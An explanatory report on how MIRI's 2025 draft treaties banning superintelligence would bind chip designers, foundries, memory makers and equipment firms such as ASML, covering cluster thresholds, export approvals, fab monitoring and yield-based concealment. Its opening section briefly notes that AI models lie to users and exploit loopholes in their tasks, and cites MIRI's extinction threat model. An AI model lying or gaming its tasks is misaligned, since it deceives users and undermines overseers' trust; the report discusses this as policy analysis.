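# What a superintelligence ban would require of semiconductor makers

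## The proposed ban and the companies that make AI chips

A superintelligence ban would be an international agreement in which governments forbid anyone, including themselves, to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such agreement exists, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published two drafts of one in 2025. Under both, states would gather most of the world's AI chips into sites open to international inspection and track every new chip from the factory onward. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed mainly to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. A handful of companies design and build nearly all of these chips, so they would have to do much of the practical work of a ban.

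### Why MIRI would control chips

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a ban because they believe artificial superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. An automated training process, rather than a programmer, sets the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine a modern AI's behaviour, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers or edit them to give it different ones. Developers have not managed to stop their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. MIRI expects harder versions of these problems in systems so capable that nobody could correct a failure afterwards.

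Many researchers put the danger far lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the second draft, argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. It also describes a collective action problem in which each developer expects a rival to go ahead if it stops, so a halt that covers only the cautious developers would achieve little.

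A ban would be hard to enforce by inspecting software, because anyone can copy it. MIRI's *Summary* of the second draft gives this difficulty as the reason for acting mainly on hardware. Chips are physical and expensive, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips outside China for $100 billion, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* for counting chip sales works out at about $25,000 each.

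Limits on hardware alone would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. Both drafts therefore also restrict some AI research, including research on better chips.

### The two drafts

The first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared online alongside the book in September 2025, and the second followed in November. Both have the same fifteen-article structure and the same limits on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. They prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must be reported in advance and are open to monitoring. Post-training, which is further training of an existing model, is limited to 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low, since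 DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

The drafts differ most over who would be in charge. The September draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), built much like the bodies that oversee nuclear energy and chemical weapons. Every state that joins gets a vote in its general conference. A 15-seat executive council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, supervises the inspectors. Most council decisions need a simple majority.

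In the November draft, the executive council has two initial members, the United States and China. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which does the daily work. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies and keeps the agreement easy to change. But the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, where much of the chip industry is located, would start without a seat. The council can add members, and Scher and colleagues mention states with leverage over AI development as candidates.

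The November draft's other changes make it stricter in some ways and looser in others. The September draft allows a proposed training run between the two thresholds to go ahead if the ISIA has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days, while the November draft requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The November draft also adds a power to cap the number of AI chips produced each year, but it restricts less research, exempting specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

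Both omit much of what a chipmaker would need to know. The precise definition of an AI chip, the list of factories that count as AI chip producers and the methods for monitoring them are left to annexes that nobody has written. MIRI describes its numerical thresholds as guesses.

### The 16-chip line

Chips differ in speed, so the drafts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. The November draft sets this at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (FP16), or a "total processing performance" of 15,824, which is 989 multiplied by the bit length, 16. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers (FP8), so the product stays the same. A chip therefore gets much the same score whichever format its maker advertises.

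Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses a similar unit based on 8-bit operations. Its *AI Chip Sales* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100s. The group warns that such ratios are based on chip specifications and that actual performance can differ.

A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity whose chips are in the same place, work together over a network, or have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second in total. Parties would have to keep every covered cluster in a declared facility, a site reported to the monitoring body (the ISIA or the CTB) and open to its inspectors. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building have exactly 16 H100-equivalents, so they would not be covered, but adding a third server would make all three a covered cluster. A single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 system,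 which holds 72 chips, would also be covered.

The November draft adds a second test, for memory, with a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. The H200, a later version of the H100, has similar computing speed but 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. An owner could therefore keep 16 H200s undeclared under the September definition but only nine under the November one.

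The number 16 comes from a calculation about time. At FP8 an H100 peaks at about 1,978 trillion operations per second, and training in practice achieves perhaps half of the peak, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then deliver

16 × 1,978 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At that rate, someone with 16 undeclared chips could pass the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP by training a model from scratch would take a hundred times as long, almost exactly two years.

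The limit on post-training is easier to evade, a weakness the paper does not discuss. By the same arithmetic, those 16 chips would reach the post-training ceiling of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. An owner could then keep training an existing open model past the legal limit on hardware that nobody inspects.

Algorithmic progress would also make the threshold less effective. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, a model that initially took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 10²² a little over four years later, which 16 H100s could perform in a week. The threshold therefore makes sense only alongside the research restrictions, and only to the extent that they work.

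In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest "eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024" as a safe threshold, which is half the drafts' limit. A ninth would be illegal unless the international authority monitored it. Eight H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. On the book's website, they argue that setting the limit too high could kill everyone, while setting it too low would hamper a few people's projects. Nine H100s cost at least $270,000, so either limit would affect few private owners. Sixteen, the drafts' limit, cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the higher number partly because small clusters are hard to find, and they leave open a later cut to eight.

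Either number is tiny compared with the world's cumulative stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, over 900,000 times the 16-chip threshold.

### From design to server

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone can train a model on it. Nvidia's chips are a natural example because Nvidia sells the most.

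Chip production begins with design, which means laying out the circuits. Nvidia designs its own chips but owns no factory to make them. It shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, which Voronoi's *Ranked* puts at about 65.5% of the computing capacity shipped by the leading designers. *Ranked* puts Google at about 22%, AMD and Amazon at about 5% each, and China's Huawei at about 3%. *Nvidia Fiscal Q2* (Kindig, 2026) reports that some industry researchers expect Nvidia's share of the accelerator market to drop from roughly 90% to around 70% by the end of 2026, as the big cloud companies install their own chips. The two sources probably measure different things, since Voronoi's figure for Nvidia was already below 70% in 2025.

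Two companies can also split responsibility for a design. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, but the American firm Broadcom does the physical design, places the manufacturing orders, and sells the chips to Google. A rule that puts a duty on "the designer" would have to specify which company that is.

Next, a factory has to print the design onto silicon. For the most advanced chips, this takes EUV lithography, which projects the circuit pattern with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all of the world's EUV machines.

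Factories that use these machines to make chips to other companies' designs are called foundries. They etch and layer silicon wafers to produce logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The market research firm TrendForce estimated that Taiwan's TSMC took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4% (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026).

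Those shares cover the whole foundry business, including simple power-control chips, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced logic dies for AI chips. They added that most AI chips were made with one family of TSMC processes, which probably only two or three plants could run.

A logic die is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. The main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Supply for 2026 has been short. According to The Business Engineer, a business analysis site, Micron could meet only 55–60% of its core customers' demand, and the two Korean firms raised prices for one generation of HBM by nearly 20%.

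Advanced packaging then joins logic dies and HBM into one finished chip. TSMC also leads this step with its CoWoS process, and it planned to expand capacity from about 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 95,000 in 2026. TSMC therefore handles many chips twice, once as bare silicon and once as a nearly complete product. TSMC and contract firms, the largest of which is Taiwan's ASE, share the work of testing chips and removing defective ones.

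More companies take part in the final step, building the chips into servers. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that these brought in only about a fifth of its data-centre revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of the others, and some cloud companies build their own.

This supply chain is easier to monitor at the start than at the end. One firm makes the EUV machines, one makes most of the advanced dies, and three make the memory. By the time a chip is in a server, many more companies, along with their distributors and customers, may have handled it. Both drafts start monitoring at fabrication, before the chips spread out. China's chip industry is a partial exception because it is building a second supply chain at home.

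### How a treaty would reach a company

Both draft treaties bind the states that join them, and neither places a duty directly on Nvidia, TSMC or any other company. Each party "shall ensure" that covered clusters are in declared facilities, and no party "shall sell or transfer" AI chips without authorisation. These duties would apply to a company through the law of the country where it operates.

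Scher and colleagues point to chemical weapons as a precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to ban such weapons and to open parts of their chemical industry to international inspectors. The treaty did not bind American companies directly, so Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 to make its requirements enforceable under American law. The Act made it a crime for any person to produce or possess a chemical weapon. It also authorized the government to collect reports from private companies and to bring inspectors into their plants, with a warrant if the owner refused. The Department of Commerce then wrote regulations listing the chemicals and quantities that companies must report.

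Countries could implement a chip agreement in the same way. Both drafts require each party to give the monitoring body a register of its covered clusters, with serial numbers where available, and to update it every 90 days. To compile that register, the United States would need a statute that lets an agency demand the data from chip sellers and data-centre owners, regulations that set the format and deadlines, and penalties for false entries. South Korea would need equivalent rules for SK Hynix and Samsung, as would the Netherlands for ASML.

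Legislatures would have to pass most of the necessary law before the agreement took effect, because the MIRI drafts give states 120 days from that date to find their covered clusters and move them into declared facilities. The American Act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention passed in October 1998, eighteen months after the convention took effect in April 1997.

American owners might also object that the government was taking their property. Scher and colleagues answer that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows this for public purposes if the government pays fair compensation. They add that their draft does not require governments to own the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands and under inspection.

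Taiwan hosts the most important chip factories in the world, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it could probably not join the ban as an ordinary party. The proposed solution is to copy Taiwan's position on nuclear weapons. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but regards itself as bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. This precedent does not settle the political question of whether China would accept a similar arrangement for TSMC.

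In a seminar talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, one of the co-authors said such comparisons show that governments have done similar things before "to some extent", but warned against concluding that the plan is therefore normal or sure to work.

Neither draft is in force, no government has signed one, and the drafters do not expect that to change soon. The conference version of the November paper, published in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), still states in its abstract that the political will does not exist. MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, after a crisis or a shift in public opinion, and proposes to reach a ban in stages. In the first stage, the United States and China would begin research on verification, share limited information, and each start to track AI chips within its own borders, without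 promising to stop training large models. Chip companies could therefore face the first of these duties years before any ban existed.

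## What ASML and other equipment makers would have to do

Both MIRI drafts would make it harder to sell chipmaking machines than chips. A state that had joined the agreement could normally expect approval to buy AI chips from another member, but it would have no such assurance for the machines that make them. Under the November draft, either the United States or China could block a machine purchase.

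### Why the drafts are stricter about equipment

An AI chip usually lasts a few years, but a factory can make new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about a country that joins the agreement, builds up a chip industry, and then leaves.

As an invented example, suppose AI chips last five years and a country leaves the ban with 500,000 of them, evenly spread in age. Without a factory, it loses about 100,000 a year and has none left after five years. If it has a factory that makes 100,000 a year, its stock stays at about 500,000.

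The same delay means that controls on equipment would do little in the first few years. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix already have the machines they need for their current output, and neither draft would take those away while their countries stayed in the agreement. Refusing a sale mainly affects how much a country can expand production later, and whether a country that doesn't yet make AI chips can start.

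### Who would approve a sale

In both drafts, Article VI, paragraph 4, bars Parties from selling or transferring AI chips, or the equipment for making them, unless the monitoring body authorises and tracks the transaction. Sales of AI chips to a Party have a "presumption of approval", an export-licensing term meaning that the authority approves a sale unless it finds a reason to refuse. Sales of chips or equipment to anyone outside the Parties have a presumption of denial, so the seller would have to justify an exception.

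Equipment sales to a Party would have no presumption of approval. The decision would depend on the risk that the buyer's country diverts the machine or leaves the agreement.

The September draft, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, leaves this decision to the ISIA but does not specify which body within it would decide. If the 15-seat executive council made the decision, a majority would be enough. The November draft requires consensus of its Executive Council, so the United States and China would initially both have to agree.

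This consensus rule applies to sales within a Party as well as between Parties. If Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, wanted to equip an AI chip line at TSMC's plant in Arizona, China could block the sale. The United States could likewise stop Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, from selling to SMIC. The two governments might trade approvals one for one, but they could also refuse nearly every sale. That would help hold back AI, but it would be very costly for companies that depend on selling new machines.

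The Council could consider EUV machines one at a time, since ASML sold 44 of them in 2024, fewer than one a week. It would receive far more requests for other kinds of machine. The November draft lets the Council delegate specific authorities to the CTB while keeping its veto, so the Council might let the CTB decide routine cases, such as replacing a worn-out machine with the same model.

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports today. Without a seat on the Council, it could at most join debates and see sensitive information when invited.

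Taiwan's position would be more awkward, because sales to TSMC's factories there would face a presumption of denial if the agreement treated Taiwan as a non-Party. Any special arrangement modelled on Taiwan's nuclear inspections would therefore also have to treat it as a Party for equipment sales.

### Which machines and companies the rule would affect

Both drafts define AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. They name lithography, deposition, etch, metrology, test and advanced-packaging machines and leave a fuller list to an annex.

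Far more companies than ASML would need approval. Canon and Nikon in Japan also make lithography machines, although not EUV ones. Deposition machines lay thin films on a wafer, and etch machines cut patterns into them. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the leading suppliers of both. The American company KLA specialises in metrology, which is measuring the wafer for errors between steps. Japan's Advantest and America's Teradyne sell testers, and the Dutch firm BE Semiconductor Industries sells machines that bond dies together during packaging. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC would also need approval.

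The definition depends on what a machine is used for, but Scher and colleagues note that some of the processes used for AI chips also produce smartphone chips. Article VI, paragraph 6, lets Parties trade freely in equipment for advanced chips that are not AI chips. A foundry could therefore order an EUV machine for a phone-chip line without approval and later switch the line to AI chips. Inspectors might notice the switch, but the country would already have the machine.

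An annex could close this gap by listing every machine capable of making AI chips, whatever the buyer planned to make. The United States and China would then have to approve most of the equipment for any leading-edge factory, including factories for phone and laptop processors. The drafters expect monitoring to have little effect on other products because inspectors can easily tell a finished AI chip from a phone chip. It would be much harder to tell a machine meant for AI chips from one meant for phone chips.

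The drafts count a chip as advanced if it is made with a process of 28 nanometres or finer, a generation that dates from around 2011. Buyers outside the agreement would need authorisation to buy machines for making any such chip, even an ordinary one for a car.

### What compliance would involve

The drafts give equipment makers and their customers some explicit duties. Other duties would probably follow because the explicit ones would be hard to carry out without them.

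| Duty | Basis in the drafts |
|---|---|
| Obtain approval to sell a new machine | Explicit in Article VI, paragraph 4 |
| Obtain approval to resell a used machine | Explicit, since the same paragraph applies to any sale or transfer |
| Obtain approval to move a machine between one owner's factories | Unclear, because neither draft defines "transfer" |
| Allow oversight when a monitored factory closes or changes its use | Explicit in Article VI, paragraph 3 |
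| Keep a register of installed machines | Inference from the tracking and withdrawal rules |
| Control spare parts | Inference; an annex could add parts to the list of equipment |
| Control repairs and software updates | Inference; Article VI does not mention servicing |
| Surrender or disable machines on withdrawal | Explicit in Article XV, paragraph 3 |

#### A register of machines

The drafts require registers only for chips. But the monitoring body could hardly track sales of machines, or confirm that a departing state had given up all its machines, without knowing where they were. A similar register for machines would record each one's type, serial number and location. It would also need to record what each machine produces if the legal definition still depended on use.

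ASML could supply much of the information about EUV machines, since it installs and maintains them. Its yearly sales suggest that there are only hundreds of these machines worldwide, compared with millions of AI chips. Older deposition and etch machines would be harder to list because there are many more of them and dealers can resell them without the maker's involvement.

#### Resale and relocation

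A chipmaker that replaced its machines would need the same approval to sell the old ones, even to a dealer, as ASML or Applied Materials would need to sell new ones. The authorities would have to assess the final buyer.

The November draft requires parties to give 14 days' notice before any chip transfer, domestic or international, and counts a broken chip as a working one until the CTB has certified its destruction. It has no equivalent rules for machines. National regulations would have to supply them, because an owner could otherwise declare a machine scrapped, take it apart and sell the pieces. The most valuable pieces, such as the optics and the light source, might need their own serial numbers.

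#### Spare parts and servicing

A chipmaking machine depends on its maker long after delivery. An EUV machine produces its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Tin residue gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and engineers have to clean or replace the mirror. Chipmakers also rely heavily on ASML's staff for other replacement parts, software updates and frequent adjustments.

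Withholding that support could eventually stop machines delivered before an export ban, but how soon is uncertain. In October 2022, new American export rules led US toolmakers to pull their engineers out of Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory maker. The company continued production and later introduced denser memory chips. This suggests that a factory can keep running for years without some of its suppliers' engineers, but the case is a weak guide to EUV. Yangtze Memory did not use EUV machines, and it may have had stocks of parts or help from other firms. No EUV owner is known to have had to run a machine without ASML's support, so estimates of weeks, months or years are guesswork.

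Under a ban, most servicing would continue, because monitored factories could still make AI chips. The monitoring body would need a way to stop service to a factory that broke the rules. It could require ASML to check the register before each visit and to report any machine that had moved or disappeared. The November draft already protects whistleblowers who work for suppliers, so an engineer who saw a violation could report it directly to the CTB.

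Upgrades would be harder to classify than repairs, because the November draft also restricts research on better ways to make AI chips. A software update that raised a machine's output or precision might count as maintenance or as a forbidden improvement.

### How this compares with present controls

Equipment makers already need licences for many sales, mainly to China. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to deliver an EUV machine there. Since 2023 it has also required licences for the more capable of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that uses longer-wavelength light. American rules introduced in October 2022 control chipmaking equipment and its components. They also require American people and companies to get a licence for certain work that supports advanced chip production in China, which can include servicing.

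Despite these limits, Chinese customers have accounted for about one-fifth of ASML's net revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

#### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would reduce those sales. Its Senate sponsors want to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that they cannot build themselves (*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). The original version would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and given American allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules (*Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, Tom's Hardware).

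The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22. A revised text offered at that stage, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out a longer process:

1. Within 90 days of enactment, American agencies would identify chokepoint equipment and the factories in China and other "countries of concern" that produce advanced chips. Among other things, they would assess whether any of those countries made comparable machines in high volume.
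2. American diplomats would ask allied countries to control that equipment and to presume denial for sales to the listed factories.
3. If an ally had not done so after 240 days, the United States would extend its own controls to that country's exports. The Commerce Department could postpone this deadline once, by up to 60 days.

The United States would claim authority over foreign machines that contain any controlled American content or chips made using American technology. That would probably include every machine ASML sells. If an ally refused to cooperate, the United States would also require a licence for all servicing at the listed factories. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) describes servicing as repairs, software updates and training.

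The bill covers servicing and parts in more detail than either MIRI draft. It directs the agencies to consider components such as optics, lasers, DUV light sources and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place. An annex could start from that list. The bill's scope is much narrower, though, because it concerns sales to a few countries and would expire after five years. Both MIRI drafts would last indefinitely and would require approval for AI chip equipment wherever the buyer was.

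Under the MATCH Act, China's advanced chip factories would face a presumption of denial. That presumption would no longer apply if China joined the November agreement, although the United States could still veto each sale. Scher and colleagues see permission to keep making and owning AI chips as an incentive for states to join.

#### Dutch resistance

The Dutch government has opposed the MATCH Act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "disproportionate and unacceptable", and the cabinet maintains that the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies export to China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

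Supporters of the MATCH Act have tied it to the annual US defence bill, which Congress hopes to pass before the end of 2026. IO+ reported on December 8 that the act might be delayed until 2027, after Senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and needed amendment.

The November draft would take more control from the Netherlands than the MATCH Act would, since China as well as the United States could overrule a Dutch decision to approve a sale. Dutch leaders might accept this if they came to believe that superintelligence threatened everyone. Their response to the MATCH Act suggests they would at least demand a seat on the Executive Council, and ASML gives them a strong bargaining position.

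### Giving up equipment on withdrawal

Under either draft, a state could withdraw by giving 12 months' notice that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it would have to give up its covered chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets". The drafts give equipment for making advanced chips as an example. The state could send the machines abroad, to be held under internationally approved control, or permanently disable them under supervision.

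This clause covers more machines than the rule on sales between Parties, because "advanced" again means 28 nanometres or finer. Read literally, it would force South Korea to remove or disable most of the equipment that Samsung and SK Hynix use to make ordinary memory chips as well as HBM, and the United States to do the same at Intel's advanced factories. The prospect of losing this equipment would discourage withdrawal, but it might also discourage states with large chip industries from joining.

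Equipment makers would have to do much of the work of removing or disabling chipmaking machines. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and normally takes months to install, so a country with dozens of them would need many specialists to remove them within a year. If the country chose to disable its machines instead, inspectors would need the makers' advice on which parts to destroy so that nobody could repair the machines.

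Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They also point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that withdrew to build superintelligence would have every reason to keep its factories. Other states could respond with measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

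Cutting off service and parts would be a less violent response. It would work only if a country's machines broke down before it could build a forbidden AI, and it would work best if the country relied on foreign toolmakers. The United States and Japan have large equipment industries of their own, and China makes many types of chipmaking machine and is trying to develop EUV.

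## Monitoring chip and memory factories

Equipment controls would affect where companies could build new AI chip factories. Article VI of both MIRI drafts would require existing factories to let outsiders count what they make. This would probably be the most intrusive part of a ban for TSMC and the three HBM makers.

### What Article VI requires

Paragraph 1 is meant to let the monitoring body track every new AI chip from production until its installation in a declared facility, and to prevent unmonitored supply chains from developing. Monitoring starts with the fabrication of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. A system that started with finished chips would miss any dies that a factory had set aside before packaging.

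The monitoring duty extends to factories "potentially producing" AI chips, so a plant that makes only phone chips might have to admit inspectors if it could also make AI chips. Paragraph 3 is more lenient, ending monitoring when a factory closes or changes its use under proper supervision. But a line that has switched from AI chips to phone chips can often switch back, so an annex would have to explain how the two rules apply to it.

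Paragraph 2 requires a factory to stop making AI chips if monitoring is not feasible or not yet in place. Production may restart once the monitoring body declares the arrangements acceptable. The agreement allows 120 days for gathering existing chips, but Article VI has no similar grace period. Read literally, it would stop TSMC's AI chip production on the day the agreement took effect unless inspectors were already at work there. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, so even a short halt would leave many unfinished wafers on the line.

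The November draft would also let the United States and China each veto the CTB's decision to reopen a factory. The CTB would only coordinate monitoring by the Parties, whereas the ISIA would do the monitoring itself. China could keep TSMC's AI production idle by refusing to accept that the monitoring was good enough, and the United States could do the same to SMIC. This veto would reduce output immediately, while vetoing an equipment sale would reduce it some years later.

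If monitoring proved infeasible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning the production of new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit factories to confirm that they weren't making AI chips.

### What each factory would report

Neither draft lists the records a factory would have to hand over. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a starting point, a registry of each factory's production volumes, technical specifications and sales records. The table below gives a plausible list of records for the steps that Article VI names.

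| Step | Example | What the company would report | What inspectors would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC | Wafers started, finished and scrapped, by chip design | Wafers entering and leaving the line |
| HBM | SK Hynix | Memory wafers used, stacks finished, rejected and shipped | Finished and rejected stacks |
| Testing | TSMC, ASE | Dies that passed and failed on each wafer | Passed dies, plus a retested sample of failures |
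| Packaging | TSMC | Dies and HBM stacks received, packages finished and ruined | Packages, compared with the parts received |
| Server assembly | Supermicro | Chips received, installed and returned, by serial number | Serial numbers |

The last two rows would be the easiest to fill in. A finished AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars and has its own serial number, so its makers and buyers already have good reason to track it. Monitoring HBM would take more thought, because its makers also produce ordinary memory in much greater volume. Inspectors could limit disruption by starting their count where stacking of the memory dies begins, although the drafts refer to the "fabrication" of HBM, which could include making the wafers.

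### Telling AI chips from other chips

To tell AI chips from phone chips made with the same processes, Scher and colleagues would look for a large amount of HBM and for specialised circuits that multiply matrices, the arithmetic that takes up most of an AI model's computation. They describe these features as a snapshot because chip designs change.

HBM is easy to see on a finished chip, but a logic die leaves the fabrication line with no memory attached, so inspectors there would have to rely on the die itself. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, several times the size of a phone processor, and has connections for HBM along its edges. The design files would show those connections clearly.

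Some AI chips have no HBM. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory built into the silicon. Groq's chips also have their memory on the die. Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre card, uses the same type of memory as gaming cards. A rule that relied on HBM would miss all three and encourage designers to make more chips like them.

Matrix-multiply circuits are also common in products not usually called AI chips. Most recent phone processors include a small block of them, and gaming cards have many. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's capacity by the drafts' measure, so around 48 of them would exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The September draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, but adds that the term may include other hardware that owners can effectively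 repurpose. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) excludes consumer GPUs from its analysis and leaves open whether someone could use them to break an agreement.

Measuring performance would probably work better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI paper, takes its definition from American export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance per unit area of silicon, and whether the maker markets it for data centres. These criteria would cover Cerebras and Groq chips. But inspectors would need to know a new design's performance before a factory had made many of the chips, so they would depend on the designer's data or on tests of early samples.

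*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a simpler option, which is to let factories make only authorised designs. Inspectors could examine each design once and would then only need to confirm that the wafers on the line matched it.

Checking the design would also help when a customer lies. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, Huawei evaded export controls by obtaining thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through other companies, including Bitmain and Sophgo. SemiAnalysis says TSMC's checks on the final customer were too weak to prevent this. A wafer count alone would have included those wafers, but TSMC might have reported them under the wrong customer and chip type.

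### Counting dies

A factory can know exactly how many wafers it has processed without knowing how many working dies they contain. Some dies on every wafer have defects. The share that works is called the yield, and it links the wafers going into a factory to the chips coming out:

good dies = wafers started × candidate dies per wafer × yield.

Geometry largely determines the number of candidates. A standard estimate divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, then subtracts an allowance for the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and an 814-square-millimetre die, this gives

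(π × 300²) / (4 × 814) − (π × 300) / √(2 × 814) ≈ 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63.5,

or about 63 whole dies. Using the unrounded figure, 1,000 wafers hold about 63,500 candidates.

Suppose a factory makes about 63,500 dies and 70% of them work, which gives it about 44,450 good dies. If it reports a yield of 69%, it declares only 43,815 and can hide 635.

Those 635 dies would be enough for nearly 40 clusters of 16, each just small enough to stay outside a declared facility. They would be more dangerous in a single cluster, which under MIRI's assumptions about efficiency could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days, compared with two years for a cluster of 16. The owner would still have to package the dies, connect them and hide the cluster.

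A factory could hide more chips in a larger production run. At a 70% yield, TSMC would have needed about 5.7 million candidate dies to make the 4 million Hopper chips that Nvidia sold outside China. Underreporting that yield by one percentage point would hide about 57,000 working dies.

#### Why outsiders cannot predict the yield

Inspectors could not disprove a claim of 69% by calculation, because yield depends on how many defects a factory's process causes. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses a common model in which defects tend to cluster:

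yield = (1 + A × d / α)^(−α).

Here A is the die's area, d is the average number of defects per unit area, and α describes how strongly defects cluster. Larger dies fail more often because each is more likely to contain a defect. With an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre and an α of 3, the model gives a yield of about 91% for a one-square-centimetre die and 49% for one the size of an H100's.

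This calculation usually underestimates the true yield of an AI chip, because the designer can switch off the damaged parts of a die and still sell it. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 processing blocks, but the main version uses only 132. Whether a die counts as working is therefore partly a commercial decision, and one that fails as an H100 might still be a capable AI chip.

Honest yield forecasts can also be wrong by several points. *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026) reports on the production of a chip for a particle detector. The team expected more than 90% of the dies to be fully functional, based on similar chips made with the same process, but 85.88% were. Another 4% or so worked with minor faults. The paper describes the result as roughly in line with expectations, but on 1,000 wafers of H100-sized dies, a four-point gap would be more than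 2,500 dies. The comparison is only rough, since the detector chip uses a much older process.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns of the same kind of problem in checking how people use AI chips, where methods based on sampling and approximation may be unable to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. A factory that stole one die in a hundred could likewise blame the missing dies on its manufacturing process, and inspectors who looked only at the yield would have little evidence against it.

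### Keeping the rejects

Inspectors could avoid the argument over yield by counting the failed dies too. Every candidate die would then have to be in a package, in storage or in a supervised pile of rejects. If a factory started with 63,500 candidates and could account for only 62,865, it would have to explain the missing 635, whatever its yield.

Paragraph 7 of Article V in both drafts could support this. It treats broken or defective AI chips as working ones until the monitoring body certifies their destruction, and bans salvaging their parts without permission. But the drafts do not specify whether a die that has never been packaged counts as an AI chip. An annex would need to count it as one, or the factory could throw dies away unobserved.

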